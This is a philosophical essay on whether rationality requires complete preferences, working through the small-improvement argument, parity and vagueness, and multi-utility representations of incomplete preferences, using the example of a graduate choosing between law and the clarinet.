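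On Sunday, this man can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose he ranks lotteries by their expected utility, where the utility of an outcome is the total pleasure minus the total pain it contains, not counting any on future Tuesdays. His preferences are then complete and transitive, and they satisfy Independence and Continuity, so if he is irrational on Sunday, it must be because of what he prefers.

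One argument against him is that, other things being equal, we should choose simpler theories over theories with arbitrary exceptions, and perhaps the same goes for our aims. This requirement would be substantive even though it doesn't mention Tuesdays, because swapping the agony and the mild pain throughout his preferences would reverse his preference between them, whereas no such swap could remove a cycle.

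Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* defends the man. She thinks a person's reasons depend ultimately on what that person values, so someone with coherent but very odd values has very odd reasons. She also distinguishes two ways of understanding the case. In one, which a critical blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), describes, the man's preferences change at midnight as Tuesday begins, and he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. Street says he is then effectively at war with himself, with his earlier selves plotting to make sure his Tuesday self suffers.

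If this is what seems wrong with him, a structural requirement might explain it, because we could require a person's preferences to fit together over time without mentioning pain. Suppose instead that he still approves of the operation while it is happening. His preferences no longer conflict, but it's hard to imagine what his agony is like if he doesn't mind it. So Parfit's example is less decisive than it first seems. It should still persuade anyone who thinks the man is already making a mistake on Sunday, whatever he thinks on Tuesday.

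The example is also a challenge for those who accept Gustafsson's principle. Parfit wants rationality to require indifference between an hour of agony on Tuesday and an otherwise identical hour on Wednesday. Defenders of the principle already think rationality can require indifference, so they can't object to Parfit's requirement just because it does that. To reject it, they would need to explain why it's irrational to care about what you turned down but not irrational to care about the day of the week.

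### Why take the means to your ends?

Christine Korsgaard challenges the link between means and ends, which many instrumentalists treat as beyond dispute. Instrumentalists say that the graduate is irrational if she wants to be a solicitor and doesn't post the form. Korsgaard argues that this norm can't come from the graduate's preferences.

The norm of taking the means to one's ends can't itself come from a preference. If it did, a graduate who must post a form to become a solicitor would have to post it because she wants both to be a solicitor and to take the means to her ends. But the second desire just gives her another end, and she would still need a reason to take the means to that one. A further preference would raise the same problem. So the norm must apply to her whatever she prefers, and instrumentalists have to accept at least one norm that doesn't come from preferences. Korsgaard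 goes further and argues that the norm makes no sense unless the ends themselves have some authority.

Hubin was answering a different argument of Korsgaard's, about motivation, but his paper suggests a reply. He divides Humeanism into two theses and holds that you can accept either without the other. According to pure instrumentalism, if you have a reason to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means to it. According to the thesis of desire-based reasons, your reasons ultimately come from your desires, broadly understood to include whatever you care about or value.

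Hubin thinks pure instrumentalism is innocuous. He says it is a conceptual confusion to grant that someone has a reason for an end but deny that she has any reason to produce the means. If he is right, the graduate doesn't need another desire to connect her ambition to the form, and the regress never starts. An instrumentalist can then admit that the norm doesn't come from the graduate's preferences and still hold that all her ends do.

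Hubin considers some apparent counterexamples. In one, you are parched in the desert, and the Devil offers you a cold ale in return for your child's soul. Hubin's preferred answer is that you have a reason to accept, but your other reasons are so much weightier that it would be misleading to mention it. In another, a psychosurgeon offers to operate on your estranged brother to make him respect you. Here, Hubin says, you may have no reason at all to accept, because you never wanted your brother's respect "that way".

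The second answer splits an outcome in two, as Maurice did, and carries the same danger. The graduate could say that she never wanted to be a solicitor who had posted a form. If we always accept such excuses, nobody ever fails to take the means to an end. Hubin sets the same limit as Mamou, describing outcomes only in as much detail as the agent cares about, so the graduate's excuse fails if she doesn't mind posting forms.

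Korsgaard's argument weakens one common objection to completeness. If instrumentalists accept a norm that doesn't come from anyone's preferences, they can't reject completeness just because it doesn't either. But completeness is harder to defend in Hubin's way. Someone sounds confused if she says "I have a reason to become a solicitor and no reason to do anything that would make me one", but not if she says "I prefer tea to coffee, but I have no view about law and the clarinet". The link between means and ends doesn't help her form a view, either. Without a preference between the careers, she has no basis for choosing between posting the form and practising for an audition.

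### Where completeness belongs

Philosophers now often distinguish structural rationality, which is coherence among a person's attitudes, from substantive rationality, which is responding well to reasons. Alex Worsnip defends the distinction and thinks neither kind reduces to the other. Benjamin Kiesewetter thinks rationality consists entirely in responding to reasons, and tries to explain apparent requirements of coherence on that basis.

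Completeness differs from Transitivity, Independence and Continuity, although it looks structural at first. Those three axioms all have the form "if you have these preferences, then you must have those", so a person with no preferences at all satisfies them but violates completeness.

A person can still be incoherent partly because she lacks an attitude, as the graduate is when she wants to be a solicitor but doesn't intend to post the form. She can fix this by giving up her ambition. But if she has a gap between law and the clarinet, she can't complete her preferences by giving something up. Daniel Fogal describes structural rationality as pressure that a person's attitudes exert on one another, and on that view it's hard to see which of her attitudes would press her to fill the gap.

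Wedgwood draws a similar distinction. Following the philosopher James Joyce, he separates coherence axioms, such as transitivity, from what they call structure axioms, which include completeness. Despite the name, a structure axiom in this sense may not be a structural requirement. Preferences that maximise expected utility must satisfy the coherence axioms. But if strength of preference is a real psychological fact, they needn't satisfy the structure axioms, which theorists use to prove that a utility function exists.

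Wedgwood also notes that the theorems require complete preferences over an infinite set of prospects. He doubts that human beings could have infinitely many preferences, and thinks that rationality can't require the impossible. But this objection doesn't rule out a more limited norm. Wedgwood says it isn't obviously wrong to claim that an ideally rational agent would make up her mind about every pair of prospects she has considered. The graduate has considered both careers, so she would violate that norm.

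Joyce settles for the weaker condition that others take from Jeffrey, which requires only that any gaps in a person's preferences could be filled coherently. This really is a requirement of coherence, and a person with no preferences satisfies it.

Completeness might instead follow from a substantive requirement. Suppose that for any two options, our reasons either favour one of them or support indifference. Someone who responded perfectly to those reasons would have complete preferences, and the graduate's gap would show that she had missed something about law or the clarinet. But if our reasons sometimes do neither, a person who responds to them perfectly might have a gap in their preferences, and in some cases rationality might require one.

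## Can a rational person lack a preference without being indifferent?

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem gave completeness its central place in the theory of choice, but they thought it "very dubious" that treating people's preferences as complete was appropriate or even convenient, as Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl report in *Consequences of comparability* (2021). In 1962, Aumann wrote that several axioms of utility theory, including completeness, describe people inaccurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a norm.

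### Aumann's doubts

Aumann gave three kinds of example:

- A choice can be so hypothetical that a person will never face it, and he may feel that he can't reach an honest decision about it.
- A choice can be too complex for intuition, and he may prefer not to make it at all.
- A person can make rough comparisons without exact ones. He prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea. If the chances are the other way round, he prefers the lottery. But he won't say at exactly what odds his preference switches.

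Aumann asked whether it is rational to force decisions in such cases. In the first two, it's easy to agree with him that it isn't. Forming a preference takes effort, and we don't call people irrational for failing to multiply large numbers that they have no use for. But someone could agree with all this and still think that a person who did make the effort should end up with a preference or be indifferent. (Whether a reasoner without our limits would do so is a separate question.)

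The cocoa example is a bigger problem for defenders of completeness, because hot drinks are familiar and simple. Suppose the man prefers tea to coffee, and let p be the lottery's chance of coffee. If he satisfies all four axioms, there is exactly one value of p at which he is indifferent between the lottery and the cocoa. With a utility of 0 for coffee and 1 for tea, the lottery's expected utility is 1 − p, so indifference at p = 0.6 gives cocoa a utility of 0.4.

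Suppose he has no preference between the cocoa and the lottery for any p from 0.4 to 0.6. He still prefers a lottery with a 50% chance of coffee to one with a 51% chance, but he has no preference between the cocoa and either lottery. This is the same pattern as the graduate's, with one percentage point in place of the extra pound. Aumann's description doesn't quite establish that the man has such a gap, since someone who won't name a break-even point might have one but be unable to find it.

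### The small-improvement argument

Leonard Savage suggested testing for indifference by slightly improving one of two options in 1954, and Ronald de Sousa turned the test into an argument in 1974. De Sousa's example is a woman who has no preference between $1,000 and her virtue. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, but she still doesn't prefer $1,500 to her virtue.

Here is the argument for the graduate, where A is the legal job, A+ is the same job with an extra pound, and B is the clarinettist's job:

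1. She doesn't prefer A to B or B to A.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She doesn't prefer A+ to B.
4. If she is rational, prefers A+ to A, and is indifferent between A and B, then she prefers A+ to B.
5. So if she is rational, she isn't indifferent between A and B.
6. So if she is rational, she has a preferential gap between A and B.

To conclude that rationality allows gaps, we also have to assume that a rational person can have the attitudes in steps 1 to 3. The argument is appealing mostly because the graduate seems so ordinary.

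Raz's version of the argument is about which of two careers is better, and he takes it to show that they are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher. We fill in the details until it's as plausible as possible that neither career is better, then add $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. It doesn't seem to follow that the legal career is now better. Chang agrees with Raz that neither of the original careers is better and that they aren't equally good, but she thinks we can still compare them. On her view they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

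She thinks such options are comparable because of what is known as the chaining argument. An orchestral job could be so dreary and badly paid that the legal job is clearly better, which makes the two jobs comparable. We could then improve the orchestral job in tiny steps until it becomes the one the graduate has been offered. If no tiny improvement can turn comparable options into incomparable ones, the jobs must still be comparable at the end. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable with" is vague and that the argument illegitimately relies on this vagueness. By similar steps, we could remove a heap of sand one grain at a time and conclude that the last grain is still a heap.

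If parity were an overlap between ranges of value, a slightly improved job might not count as better than the original. Suppose the legal job is worth between 40 and 60 and the clarinettist's between 30 and 70, and one job is better only if its whole range lies above the other's. An extra pound would hardly move the range for the legal job, so A+ would overlap with A and wouldn't count as better than it. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that no representation of value by intervals is compatible with parity.

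The dispute between Raz and Chang makes little difference to the completeness axiom. Chang says that parity has a counterpart among attitudes, a fourth possibility besides preferring one option, preferring the other and being indifferent. But if the graduate has this attitude to law and the clarinet, she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, so her preferences violate completeness whether or not we call the careers comparable.

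### Running the argument backwards

Step 4 assumes part of transitivity, so Raleigh can run the argument in reverse by keeping steps 1 to 3 and assuming completeness instead. Since the graduate prefers neither A nor B, she must then be indifferent between them. But she also prefers A+ to A and doesn't prefer A+ to B, so her preferences violate transitivity.

De Sousa's own presentation allowed for this. He first described the woman as indifferent, noted that her attitudes would then violate the transitivity of indifference, and wrote that he would prefer to call her options incomparable.

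Messerli and Reuter claim that critics could avoid assuming transitivity. They write the assumption that the options are equally good as "A = B", then use the ordinary rules of logic to swap A for B in the other premises. Raleigh replies that those rules allow swaps only between identical things, and the legal job isn't identical to the clarinettist's. Allowing swaps whenever a person is indifferent between two options is a substantial assumption, and it implies step 4. Messerli and Reuter's study of people facing hard choices suggests that a majority would violate transitivity.

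The coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar violates the part of transitivity that step 4 assumes, but the critic's principle doesn't have to cover her. The critic needs only to assume that if a rational person is indifferent between two options, and one of them improves in a way she notices and cares about, she prefers the improved option. This is much weaker than transitivity, and without it indifference hardly differs from merely having no preference. A defender of completeness could call any lack of preference indifference, but then everyone's preferences would be trivially complete, and the graduate would still have no utility function. So Raleigh is right that the argument needs an independent premise about indifference, but critics seem to have a reasonable one.

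Anyone who wants to keep both axioms has to deny that a rational person could have the attitudes in steps 1 to 3, as the philosopher Donald Regan does. He thinks a rational person in a hard case would judge only that she is uncertain how the options compare, not that neither is better.

### Is it just vagueness?

Broome gives a different explanation in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*. His main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student in wartime France, who could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French. If this were a case of what Broome calls hard incommensurateness, it would be definite that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good. Broome argues instead that "better" is vague and that the student's options fall in its borderline area, much as some purples are neither definitely redder than a given orange nor definitely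 not redder.

Broome uses supervaluation, a theory in which a sentence with a vague word is definitely true if it is true under every acceptable way of making that word precise. Each precise version of "better" puts the graduate's options in a single ranking, with A+ above A. If A+ isn't above B in that ranking, B is at least level with A+ and so above A. Therefore, it is definitely true that either A+ is better than B or B is better than A, even if neither claim is definitely true on its own.

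If Broome is right, the value version of the argument must have a false premise, because steps 1 and 3 can't both be true of the careers. They seem true because A+ isn't *definitely* better than B, which is easy to mistake for "A+ isn't better than B". Nicolas Espinoza similarly objects in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from the indeterminacy that vague comparisons can produce.

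The two accounts also differ about how raises affect the comparison. Suppose the solicitor's salary rises pound by pound, from a level where the clarinettist's job is definitely better to one where the solicitor's job is definitely better. If there is hard incommensurateness, there is a range of salaries in the middle where the solicitor's job is definitely neither better nor worse, and raises within that range don't change how the jobs compare. On Broome's account, each raise brings the solicitor's job a little closer to being definitely better. He finds this more natural but doesn't regard that as conclusive.

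Broome used to rely on what he called the collapsing principle. According to this principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y isn't better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Elson persuaded him that it has exceptions. Elson prefers to take his holidays in large countries and doesn't otherwise care about their size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not a better destination for him, while France might be. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which would be true only if France were definitely large. Broome accepts the counterexample but calls it highly contrived, and he thinks the principle may still hold in common cases.

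### The case for comparability

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue in *The Case for Comparability* that incomparability conflicts with the logic of comparative expressions. They claim that if two things both have a place on a scale, such as goodness, tastiness or influence, one ranks at least as high as the other. They think we need this principle to explain inferences that everyone accepts. For example, if the lasagna is extremely tasty and the ravioli isn't, the lasagna is tastier.

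One set of their arguments uses a principle called Strong Monotonicity, which says that anything good is better than anything that isn't. If the extra pound is just enough to turn the graduate's legal job from one that isn't good (A) into one that is (A+), the clarinettist's job can't be incomparable with both. It is better than A if it is good, and worse than A+ if it isn't. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) respond to these arguments in *In defense of value incomparability*. One could, for example, deny that a job that is only just good must be better than every job that isn't.

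In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr and colleagues extend the argument to preferences. They say that to prefer tea to coffee is to like tea more than coffee. It sounds incoherent to say that someone likes vanilla more than chocolate but doesn't prefer it, and the natural Finnish translation of "I prefer tea to coffee" means "I like tea more than coffee". "Like more" is a comparative, so on their view it obeys the principle of comparability. It follows that anyone who has some preferences about law and some about the clarinet either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.

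This applies to everyone, rational or not, so nobody could have the attitudes in steps 1 to 3. The graduate must either prefer the clarinet to the original legal job or prefer the better-paid legal job to the clarinet, but she can't tell which. Dorr and colleagues suspect that philosophers find gaps obvious because they assume that people always know their own preferences. That assumption isn't part of common sense. Someone deciding between two cuisines for dinner, for example, may find it very hard to know which she prefers.

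A drawback of their argument is that the same reasoning rules out intransitive preferences. On this view, anyone who likes law more than music and music more than teaching also likes law more than teaching, so nobody has ever had a preference cycle. Completeness also stops being a standard that a person could fail to meet, at least for options she has some preferences about.

Decision theorists can also question whether the argument is about their subject. Dorr and colleagues allow that people may introduce new comparative expressions that don't follow the usual logic. A theorist could use "at least as preferred as" for a ranking that the graduate has settled on and is prepared to act on. Facts about the word "like" wouldn't show that she has settled on such a ranking.

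### From the value of careers to preferences

Raz and Broome discuss what is better, as does Chang in her example of the lawyer and the philosopher. Aumann, de Sousa and *Consequences of comparability* discuss a person's attitudes, which the completeness axiom is also about. We need a principle connecting rational preference with value to draw conclusions about one from claims about the other.

Even if every career is better than, worse than or exactly as good as every other, it doesn't follow that rational people have complete preferences about careers. If one of two sealed envelopes contains £10 and the other £20, one is better, but a person who has no idea which should be indifferent. So rational preferences don't always match the facts about value. Perhaps they match the person's judgments about value instead, but the graduate can suspend judgment about which career is better. Dorr and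 colleagues acknowledge that if preferences are judgments of this kind, completeness plausibly fails. They reject the view, partly because "I prefer vanilla to chocolate although I'm not sure it's better" sounds coherent. They also mention that Broome, in 1991, accepted comparability but seemed willing to allow rational people incomplete preferences.

We also can't safely infer that a rational person will lack a preference between two things because they are incomparable in value. According to Broome, Wlodek Rabinowicz thinks that when neither of two things is better and they aren't equally good, it is typically permissible to prefer either one. If so, the graduate could have complete preferences about two incomparable careers without making a mistake. Someone who follows Hume in thinking that preferences don't have to match anything outside them can ignore the dispute about value when deciding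 whether completeness is a norm.

Vagueness is harder to ignore, because "prefers" is presumably vague too. Suppose the graduate has a complete ranking on every acceptable way of making the word precise, but the rankings differ. On a supervaluationist view, it is then definitely true that her preferences are complete, even though for some pairs of options there is no particular preference that she definitely has. That would save the completeness axiom, but not the idea that a single utility function definitely represents her preferences.

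### "She'll have to decide in the end"

The graduate must reply to both offers by Friday, and she'll end up with one job, the other or neither. Her choice doesn't show that she had a preference, although some people infer that it does. People sometimes pick an option because they have to take something, not because they prefer it. A shopper picks one of two identical tins of soup without preferring it, and the graduate can pick a job even if she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

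Broome agrees that people can rationally choose without thinking either option better. Buridan's ass, which died because it couldn't decide, was irrational not to choose. Broome also reports Chang's distinction between committing to an option and drifting into it. If the graduate commits herself to music, then on Chang's view that commitment gives her a new reason to be a musician. If she just drifts into the job, her decision needn't affect how she should choose next time.

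Dorr and colleagues consider a more careful version of the argument, on which a person prefers A to B if she is more disposed to choose A than B when offered both, and is indifferent if she is equally disposed to choose either. Suppose the graduate would toss a fair coin to choose between A and B, and would do the same for A+ and B, but would always take A+ over A. On this proposal, she is indifferent between A and B and between A+ and B, but prefers A+ to A. Her preferences are therefore complete but intransitive, so the proposal doesn't help someone who wants to defend both axioms.

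In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) take seriously the need to decide, but they don't treat every decision as evidence of an existing preference. They give the decision maker two relations. A ranking is objectively rational if she can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince her that it is wrong. The objective relation can leave some options unranked against each other, but the subjective one has to be complete because "eventually, a decision will be made".

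Both relations use a set C of probability distributions, each of which is compatible with what she knows. If E_p is expected utility according to the distribution p, then:

- f is objectively at least as good as g if and only if E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for every p in C.
- f is subjectively at least as good as g if and only if the lowest value of E_p(f) in C is at least as high as the lowest value of E_p(g).

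Suppose the graduate's orchestra might lose its funding. The clarinettist's job has a utility of 10 if the funding continues and 2 if it doesn't, while the legal job has a utility of 5 either way. All she knows is that the chance of continued funding is between 30% and 70%. The expected utility of the clarinettist's job is therefore between 4.4 and 7.6, so she can't prove to anyone that either job is better. Raising the utility of the legal job to 5.1 wouldn't change that. But the clarinettist's job has a lowest expected utility of 4.4, which is less than 5, so by the subjective rule she takes the legal job.

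This rule is very cautious, and Gilboa and colleagues call the axiom behind it extreme. Alternatively, they suggest, she could select one distribution from the set and maximise expected utility. If she settled on a 50% chance of funding, the clarinettist's job would have an expected utility of 6 and she would take it instead. Both rules give her complete preferences and respect everything she can justify, but they lead to different careers, and she can't work out which rule to use just from knowing that she has to decide.

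Gilboa and colleagues want the subjective relation to be consistent as well as complete. Otherwise, they say, an expert might carefully advise a client and then be appalled by what she did in cases the advice didn't cover. That is a good reason to want a policy for making decisions. But they describe some of the resulting rankings as nearly arbitrary. A critic of completeness can accept that people need such a policy while denying that they must have had a preference in each case before adopting it.

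The model also leaves out gaps that don't come from missing information, because its decision maker can rank any two options when she is certain of the facts. Gilboa and colleagues give the contrasting example of a diner at a familiar restaurant who knows exactly what the steak and the lobster will be like and still can't decide which she wants. If the graduate knows just as well what each career would be like, she has the same problem as the diner, and better information about the orchestra's funding won't solve it.

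## How does an agent optimise when its preferences are incomplete?

An agent with incomplete preferences may have no best option, so optimising has to mean something other than finding one. How we define it affects how far we can accept the claim, from the 2024 LessWrong discussion, that incompleteness is orthogonal or nearly orthogonal to optimisation.

### Best options and unbeaten options

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, disputes the common belief that reasoning about a choice is unfinished until it has identified a best option. He distinguishes two standards:

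- An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every available alternative.
- An option is maximal if no available alternative is better.

Sen's definitions are about ethical judgments, but we can apply them to preferences by replacing "good" with "preferred". Every optimal option is maximal. If an agent's preferences are complete, every maximal option is also optimal, because if the agent doesn't prefer Y to X, then X must be at least as preferred as Y. If its preferences are incomplete, a maximal option may not be optimal. For example, the graduate has a gap between the legal job (A) and the clarinettist's job (B), so when these are her only offers, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

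In Sen's example, a terrorist group threatens to destroy the historic city of Nineveh, killing nobody, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf can prevent only one of these attacks. Sen thinks Ashraf might reason as far as anyone could and still not rank the two outcomes, even as equally bad. But he could rank either outcome above the destruction of all of Iraq, so he could rule out any option that led to that.

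Sen calls this kind of incompleteness assertive, because it is a conclusion of Ashraf's reasoning. Incompleteness is tentative if more information or reflection could remove it. Buridan's ass probably had the tentative kind, since one haystack was very likely bigger and the ass couldn't tell which. Sen says that advising the ass to find out more would evade the question of what it should do now. Similarly, he had noted in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that we may have to choose even if we haven't finished judging.

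In both kinds of case, Sen recommends choosing a maximal option. The graduate can follow this advice without passing up a job she prefers, but it doesn't help her choose between A and B.

### Aumann's one-way utility

No utility function can give one of the graduate's options a higher number than another exactly when she prefers it. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that asks for less. If E_u(X) is the expected value of the function u for the lottery X, his representation requires that:

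- if X ≻ Y, then E_u(X) > E_u(Y);
- if X ∼ Y, then E_u(X) = E_u(Y).

The converses needn't hold. Suppose u assigns 5 to both A and B, and 5.01 to A+, the legal job with the extra pound. This respects her preference for A+ over A. But A+ also has a higher number than B, although she doesn't prefer it to B, and A has the same number as B, although she isn't indifferent between them. Giving B a 7 would respect her preferences among these three jobs equally well.

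As Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, an agent that maximises a function like this will always choose a maximal option. If the agent strictly preferred some available Y to its choice X, Y would have a higher expected utility than X, so X couldn't have had the highest. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore still choose by maximising a number, and it will never choose an option when it prefers another available one.

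The drawback is that we can't work out the agent's preferences from the function. If we knew only that the function assigned 7 to B and 5 to A, we couldn't tell whether the graduate preferred the clarinet or had no preference.

In a 1964 correction to his paper, Aumann reported that Theorem B was false as stated. It is true if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, or if we strengthen the paper's Archimedean assumption, a form of continuity. Theorem C needed a corresponding change. (*Another Corrigendum to Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* corrected a minor error in 2019.) So a theorist who drops completeness has to be careful about which version of continuity to assume.

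If we ignore lotteries and the set of options is countable, an agent has a one-way utility function, which gives the preferred option of any pair a higher number, if and only if the agent's strict preferences contain no cycles. Manzini and Mariotti (2004) rely on this theorem, which is due to Bridges, in *How vague can one be?*. The gaps in the graduate's preferences therefore don't rule out such a function.

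### A family of utility functions

To represent gaps as well as preferences, we need more than one utility function. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, proved the central theorem. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, there is a set U of utility functions such that:

X ≽ Y if and only if E_u(X) ≥ E_u(Y) for every u in U

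The theorem applies when the possible prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list does. It also requires a fairly strong form of continuity. If one sequence of lotteries approaches X and another approaches Y, and the agent weakly prefers each lottery in the first sequence to the corresponding lottery in the second, it must also weakly prefer X to Y.

We can then read each of the four attitudes off the set:

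| Expected utilities of X and Y | The agent's attitude |
|---|---|
| X's is at least as high for every function, and higher for at least one | X ≻ Y |
| Y's is at least as high for every function, and higher for at least one | Y ≻ X |
| They are equal for every function | X ∼ Y |
| X's is higher for one function and Y's is higher for another | X ∥ Y |

Evren compares such an agent to a coalition of people who follow the Pareto rule, so the coalition prefers X to Y if at least one member does and no member prefers Y. This helps explain why a small sweetening can leave a gap in place. If one member ranks the legal job far below the clarinettist's, an extra pound for solicitors won't change that member's mind.

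Adding any weighted average of two functions in U to the set doesn't change the agent's preferences, because if X has at least as high an expectation as Y under both functions, it also does under their average. Theorists therefore often work with a convex set, meaning one that contains all such averages.

The set of utility functions can also be represented geometrically. With two utility functions, we can plot each option as a point, with its value under one function on the horizontal axis and its value under the other on the vertical axis. The agent prefers any change that moves the point up, right, or both, so the preferred directions fill a quarter of the plane. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) proves a general result of this kind, where the preferred directions form a cone. If the preferences are also complete, the cone fills half the space and the set contains only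 one utility function.

### Four jobs and a coin

Suppose an opera house now offers the graduate a job drafting its contracts (C), and another offers her the same job at a lower salary (D). Two functions represent her preferences. u₁ gives most weight to income and legal work, while u₂ depends only on how much music there is in her life, so her salary doesn't affect it.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
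| A: solicitor | 10 | 0 |
| B: clarinettist | 0 | 10 |
| C: opera house contracts | 4 | 4 |
| D: the same job for less money | 3 | 4 |
| A fair coin toss between A and B | 5 | 5 |

Assume for now that the coin toss isn't available. She prefers C to D, because C is better according to u₁ and no worse according to u₂, so she can rule out D. She has a gap between any two of A, B and C, because one of the two is better according to u₁ and the other is better according to u₂. All three are therefore maximal, and no option is optimal.

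But if she settled the matter by assigning weights to u₁ and u₂, C would never be the best option, whatever weights she used. Let the weight of u₁ be w and the weight of u₂ be 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1. Then A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C scores 4. A scores at least 5 if w is at least one half, and B scores at least 5 if w is at most one half, so at least one of them always beats C.

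If she can toss a fair coin to choose between A and B, C is no longer maximal. The coin toss has an expected value of 5 according to each function, so she prefers it to C.

The graduate prefers the coin toss to C, though she prefers neither of its possible results, A and B, to C. Her preferences are transitive and satisfy Independence. An agent with complete preferences that satisfy the other axioms couldn't have this combination of preferences. If it preferred neither A nor B to C, it would find C at least as preferred as each of them, and so at least as preferred as any lottery between them. The graduate doesn't find C at least as preferred as either A or B, so the argument doesn't apply to her.

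### Does she act as if she had one utility function?

The first commenter on LessWrong predicted that agents with preference gaps would act exactly as if they followed one complete utility function, provided nobody could exploit them. The four jobs are a counterexample. If no coin toss is available, maximality allows the graduate to take C, but no weighting of her utilities makes C the best option.

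A different kind of utility function wouldn't help. Suppose some function u gave C at least as high a value as A and B. Then C's value would be at least the average of theirs, which is the expected utility of the coin toss. But she prefers the coin toss to C, so u would misrepresent her preferences.

A defender of the prediction could ignore lotteries and say that she acts as if she ranked the jobs C, A, B, D. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it is consistent with her preference for C over D. But the prediction is then much less interesting, because it no longer implies that she maximises expected utility, and the ranking would mislead anyone who used it to predict her response to the coin toss.

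The prediction does better if she can choose any lottery between the jobs. The maximal options are then A, B and all the lotteries between those two jobs, and each of them maximises the equal weighting of u₁ and u₂. Evren proves a general result of this kind for agents that meet three conditions:

- The set of options is convex, which means that it includes every lottery between its members.
- The agent's strict preferences are transitive and satisfy Independence.
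- If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it still does so after any small enough change in the probabilities of either.

Under these conditions, there is a convex set of utility functions such that an option is maximal if and only if it maximises the expected value of some function in the set.

The graduate doesn't quite meet the third condition. If we replace C with a lottery that gives her C almost certainly and A otherwise, its expected value according to u₂ falls slightly below 4, and she no longer prefers it to D. In Evren's model, an agent strictly prefers X to Y only if X has a higher expected value according to every function in the set, so she wouldn't prefer C to D. Her failure to meet the condition matters because u₂ gives C and D the same value, so somebody who maximised u₂ when only those two jobs were available might take D, which isn't maximal.

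In the graduate's case, this problem affects only functions that put all the weight on u₁ or all on u₂, and the equal weighting respects all her strict preferences. Evren credits Aumann with showing more generally that when the set of lotteries is a polyhedron, each maximal lottery maximises some function that respects all the agent's strict preferences. But Evren constructs cases with infinitely many prizes in which some maximal lotteries don't maximise any such function.

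### Should she rule out C anyway?

The first commenter might reply that it would be irrational to take C even if no coin toss were on offer. Evren discusses a rule that would have this effect. Under this rule, an agent shouldn't choose an option if it prefers some lottery between the available options, even if nobody is offering that lottery. Evren notes that Heller has suggested a similar rule.

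The best argument for the rule applies when incompleteness is tentative. Suppose the graduate expects to settle on a weighting of u₁ and u₂ one day. Whatever the weighting is, she'll then think A or B would have been better than C, so she knows now that choosing C would turn out to be a mistake.

But she doesn't know which job would have been better, and choosing the wrong one could be a much bigger mistake than choosing C. If she takes A and later decides that only u₂ matters, she will have a job worth 0 instead of 4. C protects her against that. If her incompleteness is assertive, she doesn't expect to settle on a weighting, and the argument for the rule is even weaker. She prefers neither A nor B to C, so it's hard to see what she would be doing wrong by choosing C.

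In practice, the graduate can often toss a coin herself to choose between A and B. As long as both remain available until it lands, the coin toss is one of her options, and ordinary maximality rules out C. The disagreement over the stricter rule matters only when she can't randomise or can't trust herself to accept the result.

### One choice or many

Even if each of the graduate's choices maximises some utility function, there may be no single function that they all maximise. Suppose she chooses B when the alternative is A+, and on another occasion chooses A when the alternative is B. She has never chosen a job when she preferred another. But if one function explained both choices, it would have to satisfy:

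u(B) ≥ u(A+) > u(A) ≥ u(B)

No function can do this. Evren mentions a related observation by Mandler, that the choices of an indecisive person may look intransitive because they are partly random. (Whether a sequence of such choices can leave the graduate with a loss is a separate question.)

She could avoid the problem by adopting one of Aumann's functions and maximising it every time. The first commenter's prediction would then be true of her. But she would be following a policy that her preferences permit but don't require. She could have chosen another function that led to a different career.

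Some natural policies for filling gaps don't work as well. Manzini and Mariotti consider a person who chooses the fairer of two options and uses efficiency to decide when fairness doesn't rank them. Suppose X is fairer than Z, but fairness doesn't rank Y against either of them, and that Z is more efficient than Y, which is more efficient than X. The person will choose X over Z, Z over Y, and Y over X. Both rankings are transitive, but combining them in this way produces a cycle, which can't happen when an agent maximises a single function.

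### Suzumura consistency

The graduate's preferences among the four jobs are incomplete but transitive. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that if rationality doesn't require completeness, it doesn't require transitivity either, because transitivity can force us to compare things we have no basis for comparing. In Bradley's example, a teacher knows only roughly how well three students have done:

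| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as on a par in a subject if their ranges overlap. Ann ranks above Bob because she is better at maths and on a par with him in English. Bob and Carol rank equally because each is better at one subject. The teacher leaves Ann and Carol unranked because they are on a par in both subjects. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol, but Bradley thinks that ranking is permissible, not required.

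It's a little odd that the teacher treats Bob and Carol as equal but not Ann and Carol, who are on a par in both subjects. The teacher could just as naturally have treated Ann and Carol as equal and left Bob and Carol unranked. But that ranking also violates transitivity, which requires Carol to be above Bob if she is equal to Ann and Ann is above Bob. So Bradley's point doesn't depend on which pair the teacher treats as equal.

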